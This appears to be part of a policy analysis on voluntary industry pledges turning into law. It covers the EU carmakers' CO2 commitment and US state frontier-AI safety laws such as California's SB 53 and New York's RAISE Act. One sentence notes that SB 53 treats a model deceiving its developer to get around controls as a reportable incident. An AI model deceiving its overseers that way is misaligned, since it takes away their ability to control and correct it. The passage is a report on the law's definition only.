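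### Why a firm might want a law

A company can beat its competitors by cutting its own costs, but Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it can also gain by increasing theirs. One way is to get the government to impose a product standard that the company can meet cheaply and its rivals cannot. Selling at a loss to drive a rival out of business costs money at first, whereas this can pay off immediately, even if the rival survives. In their model a dominant firm gains, without selling any more than before, if

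*s* × Δ*MC* > Δ*AC*

Here Δ*AC* is what the standard adds to the dominant firm's average cost, Δ*MC* is what the standard adds to its rivals' cost of making one more unit, and *s* is the share of the rivals' increase that passes into the market price. If the standard adds 2 to the firm's cost per unit and 5 to its rivals', the firm gains when more than 40% of the rivals' increase reaches the price. This is more likely if buyers don't cut back much when prices rise. In 1991 the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environmental Regulation for Competitive Advantage* that companies could use environmental rules this way.

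The firm may also take sales from its rivals. Suppose that complying with a law costs a leader 2 and a laggard 5, and that the law shifts sales worth 3 in profit from the laggard to the leader. The leader gains 1 overall and supports the law, while the laggard loses 8 and opposes it.

The leader supports the law only up to a certain strictness. In this invented extension, where the law can vary in strictness, each increase in strictness costs both firms more, and the leader's costs start to climb quickly once the law goes beyond what its technology does well.

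| Strictness of the law | Leader's cost | Laggard's cost | Profit shifted to the leader | Leader's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 17 | 7 | −3 |

The leader wants a law of strictness 2, because going from 2 to 3 would cost it another 3 and bring in only 1. If it has already spent the first 2 and cannot get the money back, every figure in the last column rises by 2. It would then prefer a law of strictness 3 to no law, but it would still like strictness 2 best. Early spending therefore makes a firm a more reliable supporter of a law without making it want a stricter one.

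*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) gives several examples of leaders like this. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger rules. In the 1980s Chrysler, which had given up much of its large-car range, favoured a higher fuel economy standard than General Motors and Ford wanted.

Puller also identifies a reason for leaders to hold back. If a regulator tightens its standard whenever firms find cheaper ways to comply, innovating brings them more regulation. A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so it innovates less. Competing firms face the same deterrent but also want to burden their rivals. In Puller's model, that second incentive can be strong enough that a regulator free to change the standard gets more clean technology than one that must set it in advance. Regulators may hesitate too. In 1998 the US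 Department of Energy worried that requiring refrigerators to be as efficient as the best maker's would raise antitrust concerns.

This seems to contradict Lutz and colleagues, whose higher-quality firm wanted a low minimum standard, but the models differ in whether buyers will pay for what the law requires. If buyers will pay, a law that forces rivals to improve takes away the leader's selling point. Puller assumes that buyers are indifferent to the improvement, so the leader has no such selling point.

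### Voluntary action as evidence of cost

A leading firm that wants a law still has to persuade the government that complying is affordable. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, explains how acting early can help persuade it. In the model, two firms know what a cleaner technology costs, but the government does not. The government wants to require the technology if it is cheap, but is too unsure of the cost to do so without evidence.

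Suppose the leader in the earlier example gains sales worth 3 a year from a law, and complying costs it either 2 or 2.5 a year. Only the firms know which. The leader has a net gain in both cases, of 1 or 0.5, so it would say that compliance was cheap whether or not this was true, and the government learns nothing from the claim.

Complying early is more convincing because it costs money. The leader loses 2 for each year it complies alone if its costs are low, and 2.5 if they are high. A low-cost leader earns this back only if the law then lasts more than two years, and a high-cost leader only if it lasts more than five. If everyone expects the law to last three or four years, only a low-cost leader will go first, so the government can conclude that compliance is cheap.

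If the law will matter for longer than five years, a leading firm with high costs has reason to imitate one with low costs. The government can then no longer be sure that a firm that acts early has low costs, and it may pass a law that costs society more than it is worth.

Urpelainen, in *Frontrunners and Laggards* (2011), reaches a similar conclusion about firms that act early to bring about rules that keep new competitors out. The public can still benefit, because the regulator gets a better estimate of the cost. Urpelainen's model also offers a reason why compliance tends to cost less than was forecast before the rule. If only firms with low costs go ahead, regulators will later observe low costs.

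The evidence for signalling consists mostly of individual cases. Denicolò cites the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its 1996 standards on it. Arco supported the new rules, which the industry's trade association strongly opposed. DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits when it held patents on substitutes.

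In the models of forestalling, firms want to prevent the law, so a leader's lobbying for one is good evidence against forestalling, but weaker evidence of signalling. Arco may have persuaded officials that clean petrol was affordable, or it may have had the influence to get its own product written into the rules.

### The carmakers' promise

European carmakers set themselves a target that anyone could check. In 1995 the European Commission adopted a strategy to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The strategy relied partly on voluntary commitments from the industry. In 1998 the European manufacturers' association, ACEA, promised that the new cars its members sold in the EU would average 140 g by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same level by 2009. Members of the three associations sold nearly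 all the new cars in the EU.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) set out the terms. ACEA's members would meet the target collectively, aim for a range of 165–170 g by 2003, and then consider the potential for moving towards 120 g by 2012. The Commission and ACEA would monitor progress together. If ACEA missed its target or fell too far behind, the Commission intended to propose a law, unless it was satisfied that the causes were beyond ACEA's control.

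The table compares the results, in grams per kilometre, with a steady path from the 1998 level to the target. The results come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009) and, for 2008, its *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

| Year | Steady path to 140 g | ACEA members | All makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 178 | 178 | 180 |
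| 1999 | 174 | 174 | 176 |
| 2000 | 170 | 169 | 172 |
| 2001 | 167 | 165 | 167 |
| 2002 | 163 | 165 | 166 |
| 2003 | 159 | 163 | 164 |
| 2004 | 155 | 161 | 163 |
| 2005 | 151 | 160 | 161 |
| 2006 | 148 | 160 | 160 |
| 2007 | 144 | 157 | 158 |
| 2008 | 140 | 153 | 154 |

The figures for 2001 to 2007 include a 0.7% reduction for a change in the test procedure. With the same adjustment, ACEA's 2008 figure would be about 152 g, or 12 g above the target. ACEA's average was 185 g in 1995, so its members had made nearly three quarters of the cut they needed.

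ACEA was ahead of the steady path until 2001 and behind it from 2002. The interim target did not reveal this, because ACEA's average was already within the 165–170 g range in 2000 and was below the range in 2003, despite being 4 g above the path.

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and it did so that December, a year before ACEA's deadline and two years before that of the Japanese and Korean associations. The European Commission's *Setting emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2007) explained that voluntary commitments were no longer a suitable way to make further progress.

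### What the regulation required

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 g of CO2 per km for new cars, to be achieved through vehicle technology. Other measures, such as greater use of biofuels, were to save another 10 g, so that the EU could still say it was pursuing 120 g. The regulation also set a target of 95 g from 2020.

Each manufacturer's own target depends on the weight of its cars. From 2012 to 2015 the permitted emissions for a car of mass *M* kilograms were

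130 + 0.0457 × (*M* − 1372)

A car of average weight, 1,372 kg, was allowed 130 g. A car weighing 1,872 kg was allowed about 153 g, and one weighing 1,000 kg was allowed 113 g. The cars a manufacturer sold had to meet these limits on average, not individually. The regulation counted 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012, 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and all of them from 2015.

| | ACEA pledge, 1998 | Commission proposal, 2007 | Regulation, 2009 |
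|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 140 g by 2008 | 130 g from 2012 | 130 g, for all cars from 2015 |
| Who must meet it | ACEA's members together | Each manufacturer, or several that pool their results | Same as the proposal |
| Penalty per car for exceeding the target by 2 g in 2015 | None | €190 | €20 |

The final penalties were higher than the proposed ones in some cases. A manufacturer 10 g over its target in 2012 would have paid €200 per car under the proposal and €710 under the regulation. But from 2015 to 2018, the regulation's penalties were lower than the proposal's for any excess.

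### Did the failure make the law binding?

The Commission warned in 1999 that it would propose legislation if ACEA missed its target, and it did so after ACEA fell short. That warning is the best evidence that the missed target helped cause the law.

The Commission faced other pressures in 2007. The EU was adopting a new target for its total greenhouse gas emissions, and the Commission feared that national governments would pass conflicting rules on cars. Either might have led to some kind of action on its own, but the missed target better explains why the Commission chose a law over a new pledge.

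The pledge may also have delayed the law. Without the industry's promise in 1998, the Commission might have proposed binding limits then. Governments might have rejected them, so the length of any delay is unknown. But the 120 g goal slipped from 2005 to 2012 while the EU relied on voluntary commitments.

Emissions fell faster once a law was expected. The average for all makers, without the test adjustment, fell by 1.7 g a year between 2002 and 2007. It then fell by 6.1 g a year to 140.3 g in 2010, according to the European Environment Agency (2011). The industry as a whole reached the promised level about two years after ACEA's deadline. The recession probably contributed, although the Commission found no substantial shift to smaller cars in 2008. As with the American metal finishers, the threat of a rule seems to have achieved more than the voluntary programme.

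### Why the level stayed close to the pledge

The regulation's 130 g target was exactly halfway between the pledged 140 g and the original goal of 120 g. It required cuts at roughly the pace ACEA had promised, but did not require firms to make up for the cuts they had missed. ACEA had promised to cut 3.8 g a year, and the industry had to cut 3.6 g a year to get from its 2007 average to 130 g in 2015. If ACEA had kept its promise and continued at the same rate, its average in 2015 would have been about 113 g.

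The pledge clearly shaped the law's design. The regulation's recitals cite consistency with the voluntary commitments as a reason for what the law measures and which cars it covers, and they describe the law as building on the existing monitoring system. The 130 g target, however, came from the old 120 g goal, with 10 g of the reduction assigned to other measures. The recitals do not derive it from the pledge.

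Technical cost is a good explanation for why the law did not require 120 g from vehicle technology alone. Reaching that level by 2012 would have meant cutting nearly 8 g a year from 2007, about twice the pace that ACEA had promised and failed to keep. The missed target was part of the reason the cuts would have been so steep. If carmakers had reached 140 g in 2008, the same goal would have required cuts of 5 g a year. In the agenda-setter model, a bad starting point helps a strict proposer pass a tough law, but here it also made a tough law more expensive to meet.

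Cost explains the slow phase-in less well. By 2010 the industry was only about 10 g above the 2015 level and had been cutting 6 g a year. But legislators could not have known this in 2008, when the industry's sales had just fallen by 8%.

Lobbying is a more likely explanation for the changes between the proposal and the final text. Legislators kept the 130 g figure but delayed full compliance from 2012 to 2015 and reduced the penalties for small misses. The pledge had not changed in the meantime, so it cannot explain these changes. Parliament had asked in October 2007 for 125 g by 2015, which suggests that the pressure for a softer law came from elsewhere. Comparing the texts does not show who persuaded legislators to make these concessions, and the regulation states only that the phase-in would make the transition easier.

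The pledge therefore led to a stronger duty and stronger penalties, and it shaped how the law measured emissions. Its effect on the emissions level the law set was probably smaller and mostly indirect, because its failure left emissions high.

### Leaders and laggards among the carmakers

Some carmakers had reason to want their rivals bound by law. The Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009) reports an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment that found wide differences between manufacturers. Under ACEA's collective target, a firm that cut its emissions a lot made up for members that did little, which individual legal targets would end.

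The weight formula reduced what the leaders could gain. The Commission had considered giving every manufacturer the same limit of 130 g, which would have cost makers of heavy cars far more than makers of light ones. It chose a formula based on weight to avoid distorting competition. The formula also weakened the incentive to cut emissions by making cars lighter, since a manufacturer that took 100 kg off every car would tighten its own target by 4.6 g. Parliament had preferred to base the limits on a car's footprint, the area between its wheels, which would have avoided this penalty.

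The case is therefore much better evidence that a missed target can lead to a law than that leading firms can bring one about. Those firms had a motive, but the reasons for legislating in the official record are the missed target and the EU's climate goals, not the firms' support.

### What made the failure usable

The pledge had a number and a date, so people could agree on what would count as failure. Legislators had no comparable test for Responsible Care's promise of "ongoing" reductions in waste.

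Public monitoring let the Commission act before the deadline. ACEA and the Commission agreed on joint annual reports, which the Commission published, and from 2002 the official figures came from national governments instead of the manufacturers' associations. This made it much harder for carmakers to deny that they were behind, though they could still argue about why, and the 1999 terms left room for them to blame causes beyond their control.

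The monitoring had two weaknesses that mattered for the law. Because the target was collective, a miss by ACEA did not show which manufacturers were responsible. The regulation therefore required the Commission to publish each manufacturer's results every year. The figures also came from a standard test rather than from driving on the road. The regulation kept the standard test but required the Commission to review the procedure by 2014 and propose changes so that it would adequately reflect cars' real emissions.

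## From AI company safety frameworks to state laws in the United States

The European carmakers' pledge contained a number that legislators could turn into a limit. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have made commitments that are harder to measure. Each leading company has published a document explaining how it will judge whether its own models are too dangerous to release. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states enacted laws requiring the largest developers to have such documents.

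### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta with a framework in February 2025. They differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps:

1. The company names the severe risks it will watch for, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model acting outside human control.
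2. It sets a threshold for each risk, usually a capability. One early example was a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree to make a biological weapon.
3. It tests its models for signs of that capability.
4. It sets out the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. These include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy.
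5. It explains who decides, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's first policy promised to pause training in that case.

A promise of this form costs a company little until one of its AI models crosses a threshold. In Denicolò's model, acting early is convincing evidence that a company can afford to comply because acting early is expensive. A newly published framework was therefore weak evidence that the company could afford to keep to it.

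Governments encouraged the practice. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release with outside help, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. The companies intended these commitments as an interim measure, to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

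At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, more than three months before the Seoul summit. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made.

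That was true of part of the bill. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have made developers write, follow and publish a "safety and security protocol", which is a safety framework under another name. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. But it also contained duties that went beyond the White House and Seoul pledges. A developer would have had to:

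- take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon;
- keep the ability to shut a model down completely;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This resembled the Seoul promise, except that a court could have overruled the company's view of which risks were too great.

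Another clause of SB 1047 would have given voluntary practice a legal role. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how the quality of its protocol compared with that of developers with similarly powerful models. If one company improved its safeguards, its rivals would have found it harder to defend weaker ones. The Clean Air Act similarly ties pollution limits to the best-performing plants, although SB 1047 made the comparison only one of several factors.

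OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. Meta warned that it would deter companies from releasing models for others to download and modify. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes. In August 2024 legislators removed a planned state division for frontier models from the bill and limited the penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not endorse it.

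The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people used a model in a risky setting.

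### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged Wiener to add safety rules to a new bill, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a narrower, "light-touch" bill meant to implement the group's recommendations.

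Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. The table compares both texts with the pledges.

| Subject | White House and Seoul pledges | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Companies promise to publish one | Compulsory before training | Compulsory, and the company must comply with it |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Each company sets its own |
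| Testing | Tests by staff and outsiders | Compulsory, with records detailed enough to repeat the tests | The company describes its approach and publishes summaries of results |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights | Reasonable protection, plus a shutdown capability | The company describes how it protects unreleased weights |
| Incidents | General promise to share information | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
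| Whistleblowers | No protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on severe risks |
| Outside audit | None, though companies explain what role outsiders play | Every year | None, though the company describes its use of outsiders |
| Maximum penalty | None | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's full framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller companies that train such models must publish basic information about them and report incidents, but only the large developers face civil penalties under the law.

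SB 53 took its main instrument from the companies. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), major developers have "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as best practice, but not all of them report consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Few statutes so plainly present a voluntary measure as both their model and their justification. However, sponsors have a motive to describe a new duty as something firms already do, because it makes the law look less burdensome.

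The details of SB 53 support the finding. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance, most of which appear in the Seoul pledge. One topic is how a company secures "unreleased model weights" against internal and external parties, which is similar to the White House commitment to protect such weights from insiders and hackers. Companies were already publishing "system cards" that describe new models and their test results, and the law lets them publish the required information in these cards.

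Other parts of the law had no equivalent in the pledges. The state can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or making misleading claims about it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public might otherwise never hear about.

In one respect, SB 53 requires less than the companies had promised, because it contains no equivalent of the Seoul pledge to withhold a model whose risks are too high. The law does not require a company to include that pledge in its framework, but a company that does must honor the pledge for as long as it remains there.

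### What legislators removed

Legislators narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. A later California State Assembly analysis lists changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers, and instead required a state department to recommend changes each year.

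The expert report cannot be the reason the audits were dropped, because it recommended outside assessment. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* quotes the report as saying that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential".

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it focused on the largest models, does not explain the overall change very well either. A successor that answered this objection should have covered more developers, but SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue test. It removed the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits, which were much closer to what the industry had opposed than the focus on the largest models was.

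The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 53 treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then a report can do little to prevent the harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts even without an injury if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

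Companies found this bill easier to accept. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, arguing that without a legal requirement, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European requirements. After the signing, it welcomed the law as a path towards harmonising with federal rules. Meta called it a positive step. An a16z representative praised the provisions for start-ups but objected to regulating how companies develop the technology.

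### New York rewrites its bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, closely resembled SB 1047 when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March. It included the ban on unreasonably risky releases, an annual audit and protection for whistleblowers. Its fines also depended on how much a company had spent on computing.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
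|---|---|---|---|
| Release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents that companies must report | Those that increase the risk of critical harm | Critical harms and incidents that increase the risk of them | Same definition as California |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
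| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $3 million |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

The version of the bill that Open States dates to 3 June 2025 already had the fixed fines but still included the audit and whistleblower sections, which appear in the New York State Senate text. By 9 June both sections had been removed. MultiState reported that Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's other main sponsor, said existing labour law covered most or all of what the whistleblower section did.

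The version that both houses passed on 12 June also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for a user's actions. Under the New York State Senate text, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the user's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable. Under the March version, it had been enough that the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

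Industry opposed even this version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *RTFB* that a16z had circulated a memo against the bill before the vote. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta, called the bill unworkable. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its definitions were too broad and worried that smaller companies could face multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations. However, the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

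Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators agree to amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the outcome and called for a federal law. A political committee funded by a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nonetheless campaigned against Bores, who was running for Congress.

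Much of the new text came from California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word, along with the ten topics and most of the definitions. In the notation used earlier, the June bill is *L₀* and California's law is *V*, although *V* here is a statute rather than a voluntary code. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's. The reporting deadline stayed at 72 hours, although California allows 15 days. California's law therefore appears to have anchored New York's penalties but not its reporting deadline.

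The shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because New York also adopted California's definition of an incident, which covers far fewer events than the June bill did.

The amendments widened the law in places. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while New York's bill had started at 100. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York also dropped the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

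New York also added a few provisions to the California text. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and help fund that office. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation.

The governors' different powers help explain why the two bills had different outcomes, as the agenda-setter model would suggest. Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047 once it reached him. Hochul could bargain over the wording before signing, and by then she could use California's statute as an alternative text.

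### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois followed quickly with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that the bill mirrored the California and New York laws and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's ten topics, New York's 72-hour deadline and the same narrow definition of an incident. Its fines match New York's, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the act also protects whistleblowers and, unlike the other two laws, requires annual independent audits.

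The audit clauses in SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all have the auditor assess a company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". That phrase is too unusual for three sets of drafters to have written independently, so Illinois enacted a clause that had already been vetoed in California and deleted in New York. Legislators can take wording from a failed bill just as they can from a voluntary code.

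Illinois softened the audit clause slightly. SB 1047 and the early New York bill called for auditors to assess in detail a developer's steps to comply and to report any instances of noncompliance. Illinois asks them to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations".

It also strengthened the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some of the same incentive to be lenient that the children's privacy programmes have.

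Another Illinois bill would use voluntary practice very differently from SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company could therefore gain legal protection by publishing a document whose quality nobody had checked. SB 315 gives no such protection for publishing a framework.

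### Can a company write itself an easy framework?

Supporters of these laws argue that they turn promises into duties. A company that ignored its framework once risked only some bad publicity, but it can now face a fine. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters see the California law as a critical first step, and that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. On this view, legislators can add stricter requirements once companies, officials and auditors have experience with the basic ones.

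Critics, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reply that a company can still write a weak framework or revise a strong one. The three statutes largely support this criticism. Each lets developers define the thresholds at which their own models become dangerous, and none lets an official reject a framework because its thresholds are too high.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test any model capable of helping with a biological weapon before the company releases it. If the company releases such a model without the tests, California can fine it up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The company could avoid the violation by deleting the promise first. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification,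 so the public might learn of the change after the release. Companies have already revised their frameworks several times.

The fines may even discourage ambitious promises. If a company commits to a specific test by a specific date, the attorney general can enforce that commitment, while a promise to "consider appropriate testing" carries very little risk. Companies write these rules themselves, so they have reason to make them less precise. Ofcom's codes have the opposite problem, because their precise rules let firms see which extra protections they could drop.

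New York's requirement for detail helps counter this problem. The Illinois audit also helps, but only to a point, because the auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the thresholds were sensible. SB 1047 addressed the problem more directly. A weak protocol would not have excused a developer that released an unreasonably dangerous model, and courts could have compared that protocol with stronger ones.

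The supporters can reasonably answer that the laws have made developers more transparent. Before 2026 a developer could decline to publish a framework. Now outsiders can compare the frameworks of all the large developers, ask why one has a higher threshold than another, and see when a company weakens its own. Whether this puts enough pressure on developers depends on how much customers, employees and legislators care, which the statutes can't guarantee.

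### Which mechanisms the record supports

Anchoring has the best support, at least for the kind of duty the laws impose. The statutes name the voluntary frameworks, copy their main topics and, like the frameworks, let companies set their own thresholds. Legislators might have required safety plans anyway, since American law already requires them from chemical plants. But without the frameworks, they would probably have required an official to approve the plans or set at least some of the thresholds.

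The frameworks may also have weakened the laws, but there is less evidence for this. Several frameworks already existed when California's legislature passed SB 1047, so they had not satisfied most legislators. The veto and the lobbying before it explain the loss of the stricter duties more directly. But after the governor rejected a law about outcomes, the frameworks let Wiener fall back on a law requiring companies to publish what they said they already did. Without that option, California might have passed a stricter law in 2025 or no law at all.

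There is little sign that the frameworks prevented or delayed state legislation. Three states passed laws within ten months, and in his veto message Newsom did not give the companies' promises as a reason to wait.

The companies' positions fit the idea that firms which already comply with a rule want their rivals bound by it. Anthropic comes close to saying this openly in its argument about competition. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 315 in 2026, after the laws had moved much closer to what it was already doing. Both companies wanted a single federal standard, so fear of conflicting state rules probably influenced them too. The laws are of limited use against competitors, because the revenue threshold exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales from the main duties.

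OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit is harder to explain this way, since the audit will impose a new cost on both companies. They may have judged it affordable, or preferred a tolerable audit now to a stricter law later.

### A minimum that rises in some places

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states. In practice, these developers must meet the strictest version of each requirement. New York and Illinois require them to report incidents within 72 hours, New York requires them to describe their frameworks in detail, and Illinois requires them to submit to audits. The audit reports must be public, so people in every state will be able to read them.

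Measured against SB 53, the minimum has risen twice in less than a year, but it is still well below SB 1047. No state has restored the ban on unreasonably risky releases or the duty to report stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt. States that copied California's framework duty also copied its narrow definition of an incident. New York's law is stricter than California's but much weaker than the bill New York's legislature passed.

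Most of the increase has also yet to take effect. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later. Congress could preempt all three state laws before the first audit.

Illinois tried to keep milder federal rules from replacing the independent audits it had added. California may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal alternative only if it also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those Illinois requires.

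## Voluntary AI codes introduced while a law was awaited

The American state laws followed frameworks that companies had written for themselves. In Canada, Australia and Britain, governments wrote or negotiated voluntary AI measures and said, then or soon afterwards, that binding rules would follow. None of the planned laws has passed. The European Union passed its law first, then used a voluntary code to work out what some of the law's duties mean in practice.

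| | Voluntary measure | Law it was meant to lead to | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Code on generative AI, September 2023 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill died in January 2025 |
| Australia | Standard with ten guardrails, September 2024 | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Guardrails dropped in 2025; a different law planned |
| Britain | Companies' agreement to pre-release testing, November 2023 | Bill to make companies' commitments binding | No law; ministers considering options |
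| European Union | Code of practice, July 2025 | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

### Canada's code outlived its bill

In June 2022, before Canada had a voluntary AI code, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed changes to privacy law. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023. By then ChatGPT had drawn attention to general-purpose systems, which the bill did not specifically mention. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, the government saw an urgent need for guardrails and consulted on a voluntary code that summer.

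François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI*, 2023). The code covers firms that develop or manage general-purpose generative AI, with extra measures for systems that anyone can use. Clodman told marketing firms that the government intended the code as a temporary measure until a law was in place (*Canada releases voluntary generative AI Code*, 2023).

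Cohere, Canada's best-known model developer, was among the first to sign. DMN's *Eight organizations to join Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* reports further signatories, and Werner (2024), in *Canadian Organizations Sign On to Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, reports ten more in November 2024. Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused to support the code and complained that Canada had too many referees.

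Less than two months after those ten organisations joined, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, ending the session. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that this cancelled all unfinished legislation, so any AI law must start again as a new bill.

The best argument that the code forestalled the law is that the bill waited 20 months after its approval in principle. With a code in place, legislators may have felt less need to hurry. But in the same week that Champagne launched the code, he proposed extending the bill to general-purpose systems, the same systems the code covered. A government that wanted the code to replace the bill would have had little reason to do this.

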